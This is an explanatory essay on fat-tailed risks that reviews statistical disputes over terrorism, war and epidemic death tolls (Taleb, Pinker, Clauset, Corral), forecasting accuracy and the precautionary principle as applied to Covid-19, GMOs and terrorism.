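Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, modelled worldwide deaths per day from attacks between 1968 and 2009 without assuming that attacks are independent. In their model, each day with very many deaths makes another more likely soon afterwards, and the typical size of the extremes can change from one cluster to the next. Describing the timing more flexibly improved predictions for the last five years of data, which they had held back. Letting the sizes change hardly helped. The discussants were therefore right that attacks come in waves, but assuming a stable distribution of sizes looks less unreasonable than they suggested.

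The model gave a 90 percent interval of 194 to 2,464 for the worst day in those five years, counting only deaths above its threshold for an extreme day. The actual number was 484. The interval implies about a 5 percent chance of a day near the scale of 9/11 or worse. For five years at the status quo rate, Clauset and Woodard's lognormal gives about 10 percent and their power law about 27 percent. Part of the gap probably comes from Ross and Markwick's starting assumption that the tail is fairly thin, which puts an exponent of 1.4 more than three standard deviations from the value they assumed most likely.

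### Can anyone compute such a probability?

Clauset and Woodard used past data to estimate the probability of an attack about the size of 9/11, so Taleb's claim that nobody can do this for rare, extreme events is false if taken literally. The reasonable estimates range from about 1 percent to more than 50 percent, but they are not useless. Calling such an attack practically impossible would have meant assuming that the distribution of attack sizes had a thin tail, and the record before 1998 gave little support for that. 9/11 would have been a Grey Swan to anyone who had fitted a power law to earlier attacks, but probably nobody had, since Clauset's first paper on the pattern, with Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch, appeared in 2007.

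Taleb's argument is stronger for precise probabilities and for events much larger than any on record. If the power law held up to an attack that killed three million people, the chance of one that large somewhere in the world would be about 1 in 280,000 a year, assuming an exponent of 1.4 and 2,000 deadly attacks a year. This is far below the 1 in 8,400 at which terrorism would kill as many people on average as bathtubs do in the United States alone. With an exponent of 1.2, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000, or about twelve times as high. The same change makes an attack as large as 9/11 only about three times as likely.

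Even this assumes that the curve continues to attacks a thousand times larger than 9/11. That depends on whether terrorists could obtain a nuclear weapon or something equally deadly, and the death tolls of ordinary attacks contain almost no information about that. Evidence about how well governments guard their weapons and nuclear material would be a better guide.

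## The same dispute over wars and pandemics

Deaths in wars and epidemics have even fatter tails than deaths in terrorist attacks. Taleb's argument about war is mainly with the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) claims that violence has declined over history.

### Pinker's long peace

Pinker describes six declines in violence. Four concern such things as tribal raiding, murder, slavery and the beating of children. A fifth, more tentative, is in civil war and terrorism since the end of the Cold War. The last is in war between great powers and developed states, which have hardly fought one another since 1945, a period the historian John Gaddis called the Long Peace.

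Taleb attacked Pinker's book in a short essay that called the Long Peace a statistical illusion, and the online magazine This View of Life (2012) reported Pinker's answer that November. *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker's reply, accepts a good deal of Taleb's statistics. Pinker says his book already noted that power laws like those fitted to war deaths have no calculable mean, and he grants that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage of a catastrophic war. But he denies that the peace since 1945 is just luck, because conquest has almost disappeared, states conscript fewer people for shorter periods, and armies take a smaller share of national income. Scholars had pointed out many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so nobody chose them afterwards to explain the peace.

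This is evidence about how wars come about. The same kind of evidence lets us rule out a million bathtub drownings in a year, but it is much weaker for wars. Pinker thought it unlikely that the chance of Russia invading Europe was as high as in earlier centuries. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more than 200,000 deaths from organised violence in 2022, the most in any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. One invasion does not refute a claim about chances, and Ukraine is not a great power, but countries still take territory by force.

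Most of the declines in violence that Pinker describes don't depend on the outcome of this dispute. Pinker writes that not even Taleb would expect a sudden return of slave auctions. The economist Michael Spagat made a similar point in a talk, saying that much of Pinker's book would stand even if its claim about war were wrong.

### Counting the wars

Cirillo and Taleb made their statistical case in 2015, after Pinker's reply. They collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, beginning with Boudicca's revolt against the Romans. They also included some regimes that killed their own citizens, such as Stalin's, because Pinker and others had done so.

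A list of wars depends on what historians count as one event. Pinker counted the Mongol invasions, which lasted more than a century, as a single conflict. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb split any conflict longer than 25 years, and they write that historians who divide the Mongol invasions count between 12 and 55 conflicts. Lumping old wars together makes the past look more violent because each event is larger.

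World population matters too. To compare wars in different centuries, one can divide a toll by the world population at the time and multiply by the population in 2015, which was 7.2 billion. Applied to their middle estimates, this gives:

| Conflict | Recorded deaths | Deaths rescaled to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 1.35 billion |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 390 million |
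| First World War | 15 million | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 228 million |

The Second World War is the deadliest of these by recorded deaths and third by rescaled deaths. Pinker used a death toll of 36 million for the An Lushan rebellion, which would rescale to more than a billion. Cirillo and Taleb suspect that the 36 million figure came from a census that lost many of its officials after the fighting. Counting recorded deaths is legitimate, and so is rescaling, which measures the danger to an average person alive at the time. But rescaling enlarges ancient wars, which makes it easier to find a decline over time.

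Cirillo and Taleb get nearly the same tail exponent for recorded deaths (about 0.67) as for rescaled ones (0.63). With an exponent of 0.67, a war twice as deadly is only about 1.6 times as rare. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, the exponent still implied no finite mean in more than 99 percent of 100,000 trials. The exponent is about 0.7 for conflicts since 1500, which have better records.

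For conflicts that killed more than 145,000 people in rescaled terms, they put the shadow mean at 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The ratio rises to 2.9 with a threshold of 50,000 and falls to 1.85 with a threshold of a million. Much of the shadow mean comes from wars that have never happened. On their curve for recorded deaths, one conflict in a thousand kills about 800 million people, eleven times as many as the Second World War.

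### How long a peace has to last

Very large wars are so rare that a long gap between them is normal. Cirillo and Taleb calculated the average gap for several sizes of conflict. If large wars start at random times and at a constant rate, one can also work out how long a quiet spell would have to last before it had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

| Deaths in the conflict, at least | Average gap | Quiet spell with a 5% chance |
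|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34 years | 102 years |
| 5 million | 93 years | 279 years |
| 20 million | 247 years | 740 years |
| 50 million | 346 years | 1,035 years |

By their count, no conflict in the previous sixty years had killed more than 5 million people. If wars of that size were still as frequent as before, a sixty-year gap would have a 52 percent chance. If they had become impossible, the gap would be certain, which is only 1.9 times as likely. The gap is therefore weak evidence that such wars have become rarer, much weaker than most people would guess. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, goes slightly too far when it says that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

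Rescaling the deaths makes the gaps between wars much shorter. Wars with at least 5 million rescaled deaths are then 35 years apart on average, so sixty years without one would have only an 18 percent chance. But rescaling also puts more wars since 1945 over the threshold.

In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb tested the apparent fall since 1945 more directly. He fitted a straight line to the rescaled death tolls of the Second World War and about 206 later conflicts, which fell by roughly 156,000 deaths per conflict. He then simulated 100,000 histories that began with a war of the same size and drew every later war from one unchanging distribution. The slopes of the lines fitted to these histories had a standard deviation of about 404,000, so the real slope was well within the normal range. Part of the fall is also to be expected because the line starts at the largest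 war, and the events that follow an extreme one are usually smaller.

But this test could hardly have given a different result. Even if none of the 206 later conflicts had killed anybody, the line would have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Because the test could not have detected even an end to deaths in war, it cannot show that war has continued as before.

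Cirillo and Taleb write in one place that the data are neither for nor against a change in violence, and that "we cannot say", but in another that humanity "seems to be as belligerent as always". Their evidence supports the first conclusion. The second repeats the mistake they accuse Pinker of, because failing to find a trend does not show that there is none.

Their example of the English historian Henry Buckle is a better argument. In 1858 he declared that war was steadily declining, pointed to nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War, and asked how much of the improvement was due to moral feelings. The next hundred years included both world wars. Pinker has many more kinds of evidence than Buckle had, but Buckle's explanation probably sounded convincing too.

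### Statisticians who disagree

Aaron Clauset, who worked on the estimates for terrorism, examined the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. They closely fit a model from Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer in the statistics of war, in which wars begin at a constant rate and their sizes follow an unchanging power law. In 2018 Clauset estimated that the peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it could be distinguished from chance. A University of Oslo blog post recounts this position with some impatience, and its writers think the evidence already favours Pinker.

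In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset accepts that there is substantial evidence that some forces have made war less likely. But other forces may have cancelled them out, or a backlash against whatever keeps the peace may eventually cause wars.

The Norwegian statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort, with the political scientist Håvard Nygård, did find a change. They modelled all the sizes in the same record of wars, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on the largest, and put the most likely turning point in 1950. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel have also argued that war has declined since 1950. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019), arguing that wars have become no less deadly once they begin.

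These findings conflict less than they seem to. There are many ordinary wars, so a fall in their size is relatively easy to detect, but a change in the few enormous wars that cause most of the deaths may take centuries to detect. Pinker had made a similar distinction. He wrote that war may be less likely than before even though the worst imaginable war would do more damage, so it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall.

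Cirillo and Taleb reject this as incoherent. The mean includes the largest wars, so anyone who is uncertain about those is uncertain about the mean. They compare Pinker to someone who calls a man "extremely virtuous" except when he killed thirty students in a school shooting. They are right about the mean, but the chance that a war breaks out can fall even if the mean stays unknown.

They also go too far in claiming that a decline in homicide does not affect anyone's overall risk of death. Their own data imply that conflicts have killed very roughly a million people a year since 1500. Murderers kill around 400,000 people a year worldwide, so halving that number would save around 200,000 lives a year, whatever happens to war.

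### How a war becomes large

The fat tail may come from escalation. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) followed battle deaths year by year in wars between 1946 and 2008. Large wars became large by escalating, not by lasting a long time. One insurgency in Ethiopia killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in its last four years. A war's yearly deaths were about as likely to grow tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to shrink by the same factor.

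Wars therefore grow by multiplication, like the toy outbreak that doubled each week until doctors contained it. A simulation built from these yearly changes reproduced the sizes of both civil wars and wars between states, while versions without escalation produced too few large wars. Civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, but wars between states do not. Since 1946, wars between states have been shorter than civil wars but have killed more soldiers on average, about 93,000 compared with about 21,000. The tail exponent for wars between states is about 0.53, even lower than Cirillo and Taleb's estimates.

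The yearly figures are imperfect. Deaths did not change from one year to the next in 44 percent of cases, largely because the database often spreads a war's total evenly over its years, and the data end in 2008. Even so, the mechanism gives some reason to think that the tail continues beyond the wars on record. Someone who only fits a curve to past tolls has to assume this. The mechanism does not make forecasts precise, though. When Clauset and colleagues forecast the final size of civil wars still going on in 2008, the range of possible outcomes was enormous.

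The death tolls of single battles have thinner tails than those of whole wars. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, studied deaths per violent event from 2023 to 2025. The tail exponents were mostly between 1.5 and 2.5, high enough for a finite mean. In both countries the exponent seemed to drop before the largest battles, perhaps because fighters had gathered into bigger groups. Abdou and Johnson suggest that such a drop might one day serve as an early warning, but say the data are too poor to establish this. If battles in other wars also have thinner tails, the enormous tolls of some wars come mostly from escalation over months and years rather than from single catastrophic battles, though nuclear weapons could change that.

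### Corral's objection to the epidemic estimate

The dispute over epidemics is about method. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the death tolls of 72 historical epidemics, using a transformation to cap deaths at the world population.

The physicist Álvaro Corral first questioned the power law in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), which showed that a lognormal distribution also describes the 72 epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb had taken the Black Death's large share of all recorded deaths as a sign that the mean is infinite. But Corral points out that with a lognormal as widely spread as this one, the largest epidemic's share can shrink very slowly as data accumulate, even though the mean is finite.

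He then turned to the transformation. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, kept the exponent of 0.62 and the threshold of 200,000 deaths, set the world population at 8 billion, and changed only how the curve behaves at its far end:

| How the curve ends | Average deaths per epidemic above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| A variant of their transformation | 20.7 million |
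| A more extreme variant | 3.9 million |
| Plain cut-off at the world population | 18.3 million |
| Gradual fading, on a scale of 800 million deaths | 6.6 million |
| Gradual fading, on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Recorded epidemics | 14.0 million |

The 26.5 million is higher than Cirillo and Taleb's published 20.1 million because Corral simulated a pure power law starting at 200,000 deaths, while they had fitted a slightly different curve.

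Corral was surprised that Cirillo and Taleb's supposedly smooth limit gave a higher average than a plain cut-off. The difference arises because an unlimited power law gives some probability to epidemics that kill more than 8 billion people, which is impossible. A plain cut-off spreads that probability over all the possible sizes. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation moves nearly all of it to just below 8 billion, so the likelihood of a given toll rises sharply near that limit. With Corral's numbers, an epidemic that kills more than 90 percent of people is about nine times as likely under the transformation as under the plain cut-off. Such epidemics account for roughly a quarter of the 26.5 million.

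Corral calls this unphysical because there is no reason to think that a disease that kills most people would go on to kill almost everyone. He also thinks the world population is a poor limit. In simple models of spreading, an outbreak reaches only a fraction of the population it could in principle reach, and that fraction shrinks as the population grows. Physicists can estimate this effect by comparing outbreaks in regions of different sizes, but they would need to know where each victim died, and nobody has that data for historical epidemics.

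We can't tell from the available data which ending is right. Most of Corral's curves are almost identical up to about a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has only about a 1 percent chance of including one that large. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, historians would need records of about 15,000 epidemics. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless because the result depends more on the chosen model than on the data.

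This is convincing for most of the table but not for the lowest estimate. If the curve that averages 2.7 million were right, the 25 or so recorded epidemics above the threshold would have had only about a 2 percent chance of including one as deadly as the Black Death, which is strong evidence against a tail that fades so early. Corral included this curve to show how much the answer can vary and does not propose it as realistic.

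Covid-19 does not help to choose between the curves either. Cirillo and Taleb recorded it with about 133,500 deaths, the count in April 2020, which was below their threshold. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, close to the average of the large epidemics already on their list.

### Whether any other number is better

Cirillo and Taleb had conceded part of Corral's argument in advance. In their 2020 paper, they wrote that a tail with a remote limit looks the same as a tail with none in practically any sample, so analysts have to reason about the phenomenon before fitting a curve. They offered their results as rough estimates. Later that year Taleb and colleagues went further, writing that quantities with a tail exponent of 1 or less "are simply not forecastable". They advised looking at the exponent, because estimates of it settle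 down much faster than estimates of the mean. Corral also wants analysts to use measures of risk other than the mean.

Both sides therefore reject the recorded average as a forecast, but they disagree about whether to replace it. Cirillo and Taleb consider it too low and think a rough correction is better, while Corral thinks the correction seems informative but isn't. His table also weakens their claim that the recorded average of 14 million is too low. The true mean is higher if the power law continues nearly to the size of humanity, but it could be lower if epidemics fade out well before that.

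The choice hardly matters for the comparison with household accidents. Cirillo and Taleb's list has nine epidemics since 1889 that killed more than 200,000 people, using the later death toll for Covid-19, or about one every fifteen years. Even with Corral's lowest average, epidemics at that rate would kill about 180,000 people a year worldwide. If Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, about 7,500 of them would die each year, about seventeen times as many as drown in bathtubs.

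## Acting without reliable probabilities

People often protect themselves without knowing the odds. They lock the door without estimating the chance of a burglary, and they refuse to play Russian roulette even without evidence that the gun is loaded. Taleb uses such examples to argue that, when nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster, people should ask how badly it would hurt them and limit that harm. For example, an investor without debts can survive a much larger forecasting error than one who has borrowed heavily.

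One way to limit harm is to cap the possible loss. Someone who keeps 90 percent of their savings in short-term government debt and puts the rest into very risky investments can lose only about 10 percent, whatever the markets do. Another way is to keep spare capacity, as the human body does with two kidneys. Taleb reports that the bank Goldman Sachs saw 24 times its usual volume of transactions on one day in August 2007. Spare capacity looks wasteful on ordinary days, so organisations that aim for efficiency tend to remove it.

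In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his 2011 testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Taleb disputes that a rough estimate of the odds is better than none, because people act on numbers even when they know the numbers are worthless. He cites an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before choosing a sentence, and high rolls led to sentences about 50 percent longer. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures for rare disasters, but it does not show that officials would do better with no estimate, since they would still have to guess.

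### The fourth quadrant

A 2009 paper that Taleb enclosed with the testimony sorts decisions in two ways. One is by whether the tails are thin or fat. The other is by whether the result depends only on an event happening or also on its size. The table gives an example of each combination:

| | Only whether it happens matters | Its size matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | A bet on red at roulette | How many ladder injuries hospitals must treat in a year |
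| **Fat tails** | A fixed-sum bet on whether a war will start this year | How many people an epidemic kills |

Taleb calls the bottom right cell the fourth quadrant and thinks statistical forecasts are dangerous only there. In the cell to its left, extreme events are just as large, but someone betting on a war wins or loses the same sum however large the war becomes. He lists terrorism and epidemics among the risks whose size matters.

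Taleb's main advice is to get out of the fourth quadrant by changing the payoff, because "it is not possible to change the distribution". An insurer can do this by capping what it will pay, but a contract can't cap deaths. To limit deaths in an epidemic, a government has to interfere with how the disease spreads, for example by quarantining travellers, and this does change the distribution. The method differs from Taleb's, but the aim of ruling out the worst outcomes is the same.

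### Right about the event, wrong about the harm

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 5 percent chance happen about 5 percent of the time. Suppose that every year for 200 years a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of a storm that does at least $1 million of damage, and exactly ten such storms occur. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This forecaster's score is 0.0475. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25.

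Two firms use these forecasts to sell protection, and each collects $75,000 a year, or $15 million in total. One pays a fixed $1 million for each storm, so it pays out $10 million and makes a $5 million profit. The other pays for all the damage. If the damage follows a power law with an exponent of 1.4, these storms cost $3.5 million each on average, so the second firm should expect to pay out $35 million and lose $20 million. The forecaster's score would stay the same even if one storm did a billion dollars of damage.

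Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a fund that earns 1 − *x*² each day, where *x* is the size of that day's price move. The fund predicts that the moves will average less than 1. Over seven days, five moves of 1 and two of 0 average 0.71, as do six moves of 0 and one of 5. The prediction is correct in both cases, but the fund gains 2 in the first and loses 18 in the second. The bank Morgan Stanley made a similar mistake. It correctly expected American house prices to fall, but it lost $10 billion because its position gained from a mild fall and lost from a severe one.

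Forecasters could estimate the size of an event by assigning probabilities to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an epidemic will kill more than a thousand people or more than a million. Together, these probabilities would describe the distribution. But when tails are fat, much of the expected harm comes from the largest events, and forecasts of these are the hardest to score, because a long record without such an event is almost as consistent with a tiny probability as with one ten times smaller.

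### Tetlock's tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected much of the best evidence on how well people forecast. According to Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, his 2005 book showed that accurate long-term political forecasting is close to impossible. Taleb cited Tetlock's research approvingly in 2008. Tetlock's later results on near-term forecasting are more encouraging.

In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe a large geopolitical tournament that their own team, the Good Judgment Project, won. They trained forecasters to avoid common biases, had them work in teams and prediction markets, put the best into elite groups of "superforecasters", and refined how they combined the answers. Together these steps produced more accurate forecasts than the simple average of the crowd. By Tetlock's count, the project's Brier scores, which measure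 forecast error, were 25 to 70 percent lower than its rivals' on more than 400 questions over four years. Those rivals included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

Expertise sometimes helps over longer periods too. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* examines predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Taleb's claim that supposed experts know no more than the public is therefore too sweeping.

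In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) agree that yes-or-no bets are largely immune to Black Swans, while most real exposures vary with the size of the event and are vulnerable to them. They also warn that using yes-or-no bets to protect against such exposures can be disastrous.

Their collaboration later collapsed. In 2020 Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", and Tetlock's side replied that the research had produced well over twenty peer-reviewed publications. Those publications are good evidence that some people can estimate probabilities well, which is compatible with the 2013 agreement, but they are not evidence that anyone can estimate the size of a catastrophe. A yes-or-no forecast can still be useful in the fourth quadrant. If good forecasters give a new virus a 30 percent chance of reaching another continent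 within a month, officials can start screening travellers without knowing how many people it would eventually kill.

### Ruin

Ruin is a loss from which nobody can recover, such as a gambler losing everything or a species dying out. Someone who takes a 1 percent risk of ruin once will probably survive. Someone who takes it 100 times has only a 37 percent chance of surviving (0.99 to the power of 100), so the chance of ruin is 63 percent. A risk of 1 in 10,000 leads to the same 63 percent chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures.

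Weighing costs against benefits one step at a time can hide this. Suppose each round of a game has a 99 percent chance of adding 10 percent to a player's wealth and a 1 percent chance of taking all of it. The average gain is 8.9 percent a round, so each round looks like an excellent bet. After 100 rounds, players' average wealth is about 5,000 times the starting amount, but 63 percent of players have nothing. The other 37 percent each have almost 14,000 times what they started with.

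In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. This is too strong, because ruin is inevitable only if people keep taking the risk and it does not shrink fast enough. If a risk starts at 1 percent and halves each time people take it, the total chance of ruin never reaches 2 percent. The argument is much stronger against a policy that a society means to continue indefinitely than against a single decision.

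### A restricted precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, anyone who proposes an action that might severely harm the public should have to show that it is safe. Critics object that almost any action might cause harm. Taleb and his co-authors therefore apply the principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. For other risks, they recommend ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis.

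Taleb and colleagues apply this restriction to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can be terrible, but it damages a limited area and engineers have studied the danger extensively, so a government can weigh the risks and benefits of using nuclear energy on a small scale. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread irreversibly, and nearly everyone eats food that contains them, so Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on them. They exempt vaccines, which they think carry no systemic risk.

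Taleb and his coauthors make a weaker case against genetically modified crops than for the precautionary principle itself. A plant may spread widely without causing ruin, and by their own figures almost 90 percent of American corn was genetically modified in 2014. They reply that even many harmless trials cannot prove the next one safe. That is true, but whether a modified plant could cause ruin at all is a question about biology. They dismiss this point by remarking that nobody asks a probability theorist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. That comparison works only because the possible outcomes of roulette are already known.

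### The dispute over Covid-19

Contagion is the clearest example of the kind of harm the precautionary principle is meant to prevent. In January 2020, when the new coronavirus had caused fewer than 300 known deaths, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taleb applied the principle to it in a short note. They wanted governments to restrict travel early, because preventing a pandemic would cost far less than dealing with one.

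In March 2020, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in an article that governments were making decisions about Covid-19 without reliable data, and questioned whether drastic measures would do more good than harm. In June he and two colleagues wrote that forecasting for Covid-19 had failed. Taleb and colleagues agreed that the forecasts were poor, but thought the critics were wrong to judge the response by them, because a forecast that frightens people into staying at home may prove false as a result. They argued that bad data is a reason to act sooner when a risk is systemic, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before the plane leaves.

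Ioannidis and colleagues also calculated that in most of the hotbeds they studied, people under 65 had about the same daily risk of dying from Covid-19 as of dying while driving 13 to 101 miles. Even if this was correct, precautions were already reducing deaths.

Ioannidis also made a stronger objection, that the study of 72 epidemics by Cirillo and Taleb left out tens of millions of small outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues answer that the study covered only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. That limit is reasonable for estimating the shape of the tail, but in January 2020 nobody could be sure that the new virus would kill that many people. Most outbreaks do not, so a policy of acting early will produce many false alarms, and its measures have to be cheap.

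Taleb and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend quarantines for travellers from far away, limits on gatherings where one person can infect many, and face masks. They describe lockdowns as the result of failing to act earlier, and warn that lockdowns can do lasting damage. Commenting on the exchange, the statistician Andrew Gelman sided with Taleb on forecasting and wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

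### Can the restriction answer the critics?

If ruin is infinitely bad, as the 2014 paper assumes, then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs every finite benefit, and any imagined catastrophe could justify unlimited spending. Restricting the principle to harms that can spread rules out most such cases. One pedestrian's death does not cause others, and the Loch Ness monster, if it exists, threatens nobody outside Loch Ness. The principle is also mainly a reason not to act. Taleb and his co-authors warn that new interventions against ruin may create new dangers, and they usually prefer to remove the cause of the threat. The principle therefore gives little support to open-ended spending.

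The restriction does not rule out imagined global catastrophes. Taleb and colleagues exclude some of these by treating their probability as practically zero. They argue, for example, that ordinary natural variations are safe because life has survived trillions of them. But this evidence is biased, because nobody would be alive to examine it if one of those variations had ended life. Taleb describes the same bias in the records of surviving companies, which cannot include losses that would have destroyed them.

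Cass Sunstein argues that precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every risk forbids both acting and not acting. Restricting the principle to risks of ruin answers this objection when only one side of the choice could lead to ruin. An unnecessary quarantine costs money and inconveniences travellers, while an uncontrolled pandemic could kill millions. The restriction doesn't help when both sides carry a systemic risk. Taleb and his co-authors would apply the principle to large-scale nuclear energy, and they also want strong precautions against climate change. But a country that gives up reactors may burn more coal, which adds to climate change. The principle then counts against both choices, and officials have to compare how likely and how bad the outcomes are.

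Even under the restriction, they also need rough probabilities to decide what to protect against. Taleb and colleagues praise the Netherlands for building its dykes to withstand sea levels higher than any on record. Dutch engineers estimate those extremes with a statistical model of the tail, and someone still has to choose a dyke height and accept some chance of a flood.

But a very rough probability can be enough. Suppose an early quarantine costs $1 billion and has a 10 percent chance of stopping a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. If one alarm in 100 is the start of such a pandemic, each quarantine prevents $10 billion in losses on average. Quarantining would still break even at one alarm in 1,000. Officials therefore do not need to know the exact odds, but they do need some reason to think the odds are not as low as one in a million.

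### Does terrorism qualify?

Most terrorism falls outside the restriction. Its death tolls are fat-tailed, but an attack usually harms one place and, in a peaceful country, seldom multiplies the way an infection does. For fat-tailed hazards with local effects, Taleb and his co-authors recommend "rigorous risk management", which allows the kind of cost test that Mueller and Stewart apply to security spending.

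A nuclear attack on a city is harder to classify. It would not end civilisation unless it started a larger war, so it is not ruin in the strict sense. But the 2014 paper also mentions protecting "a significant segment" of society, which could include a city of several million people. A contagious disease engineered by terrorists would clearly qualify as ruin, since it could spread worldwide.

Even then, the principle gives little guidance on counterterrorism, because it puts the burden of proof on people who propose an action, and terrorists do not seek approval. It applies more naturally to a laboratory that wants to make a virus more contagious. A government can require the laboratory to show that its work is safe before it starts, and can refuse permission if an escaped or stolen sample could cause a pandemic.
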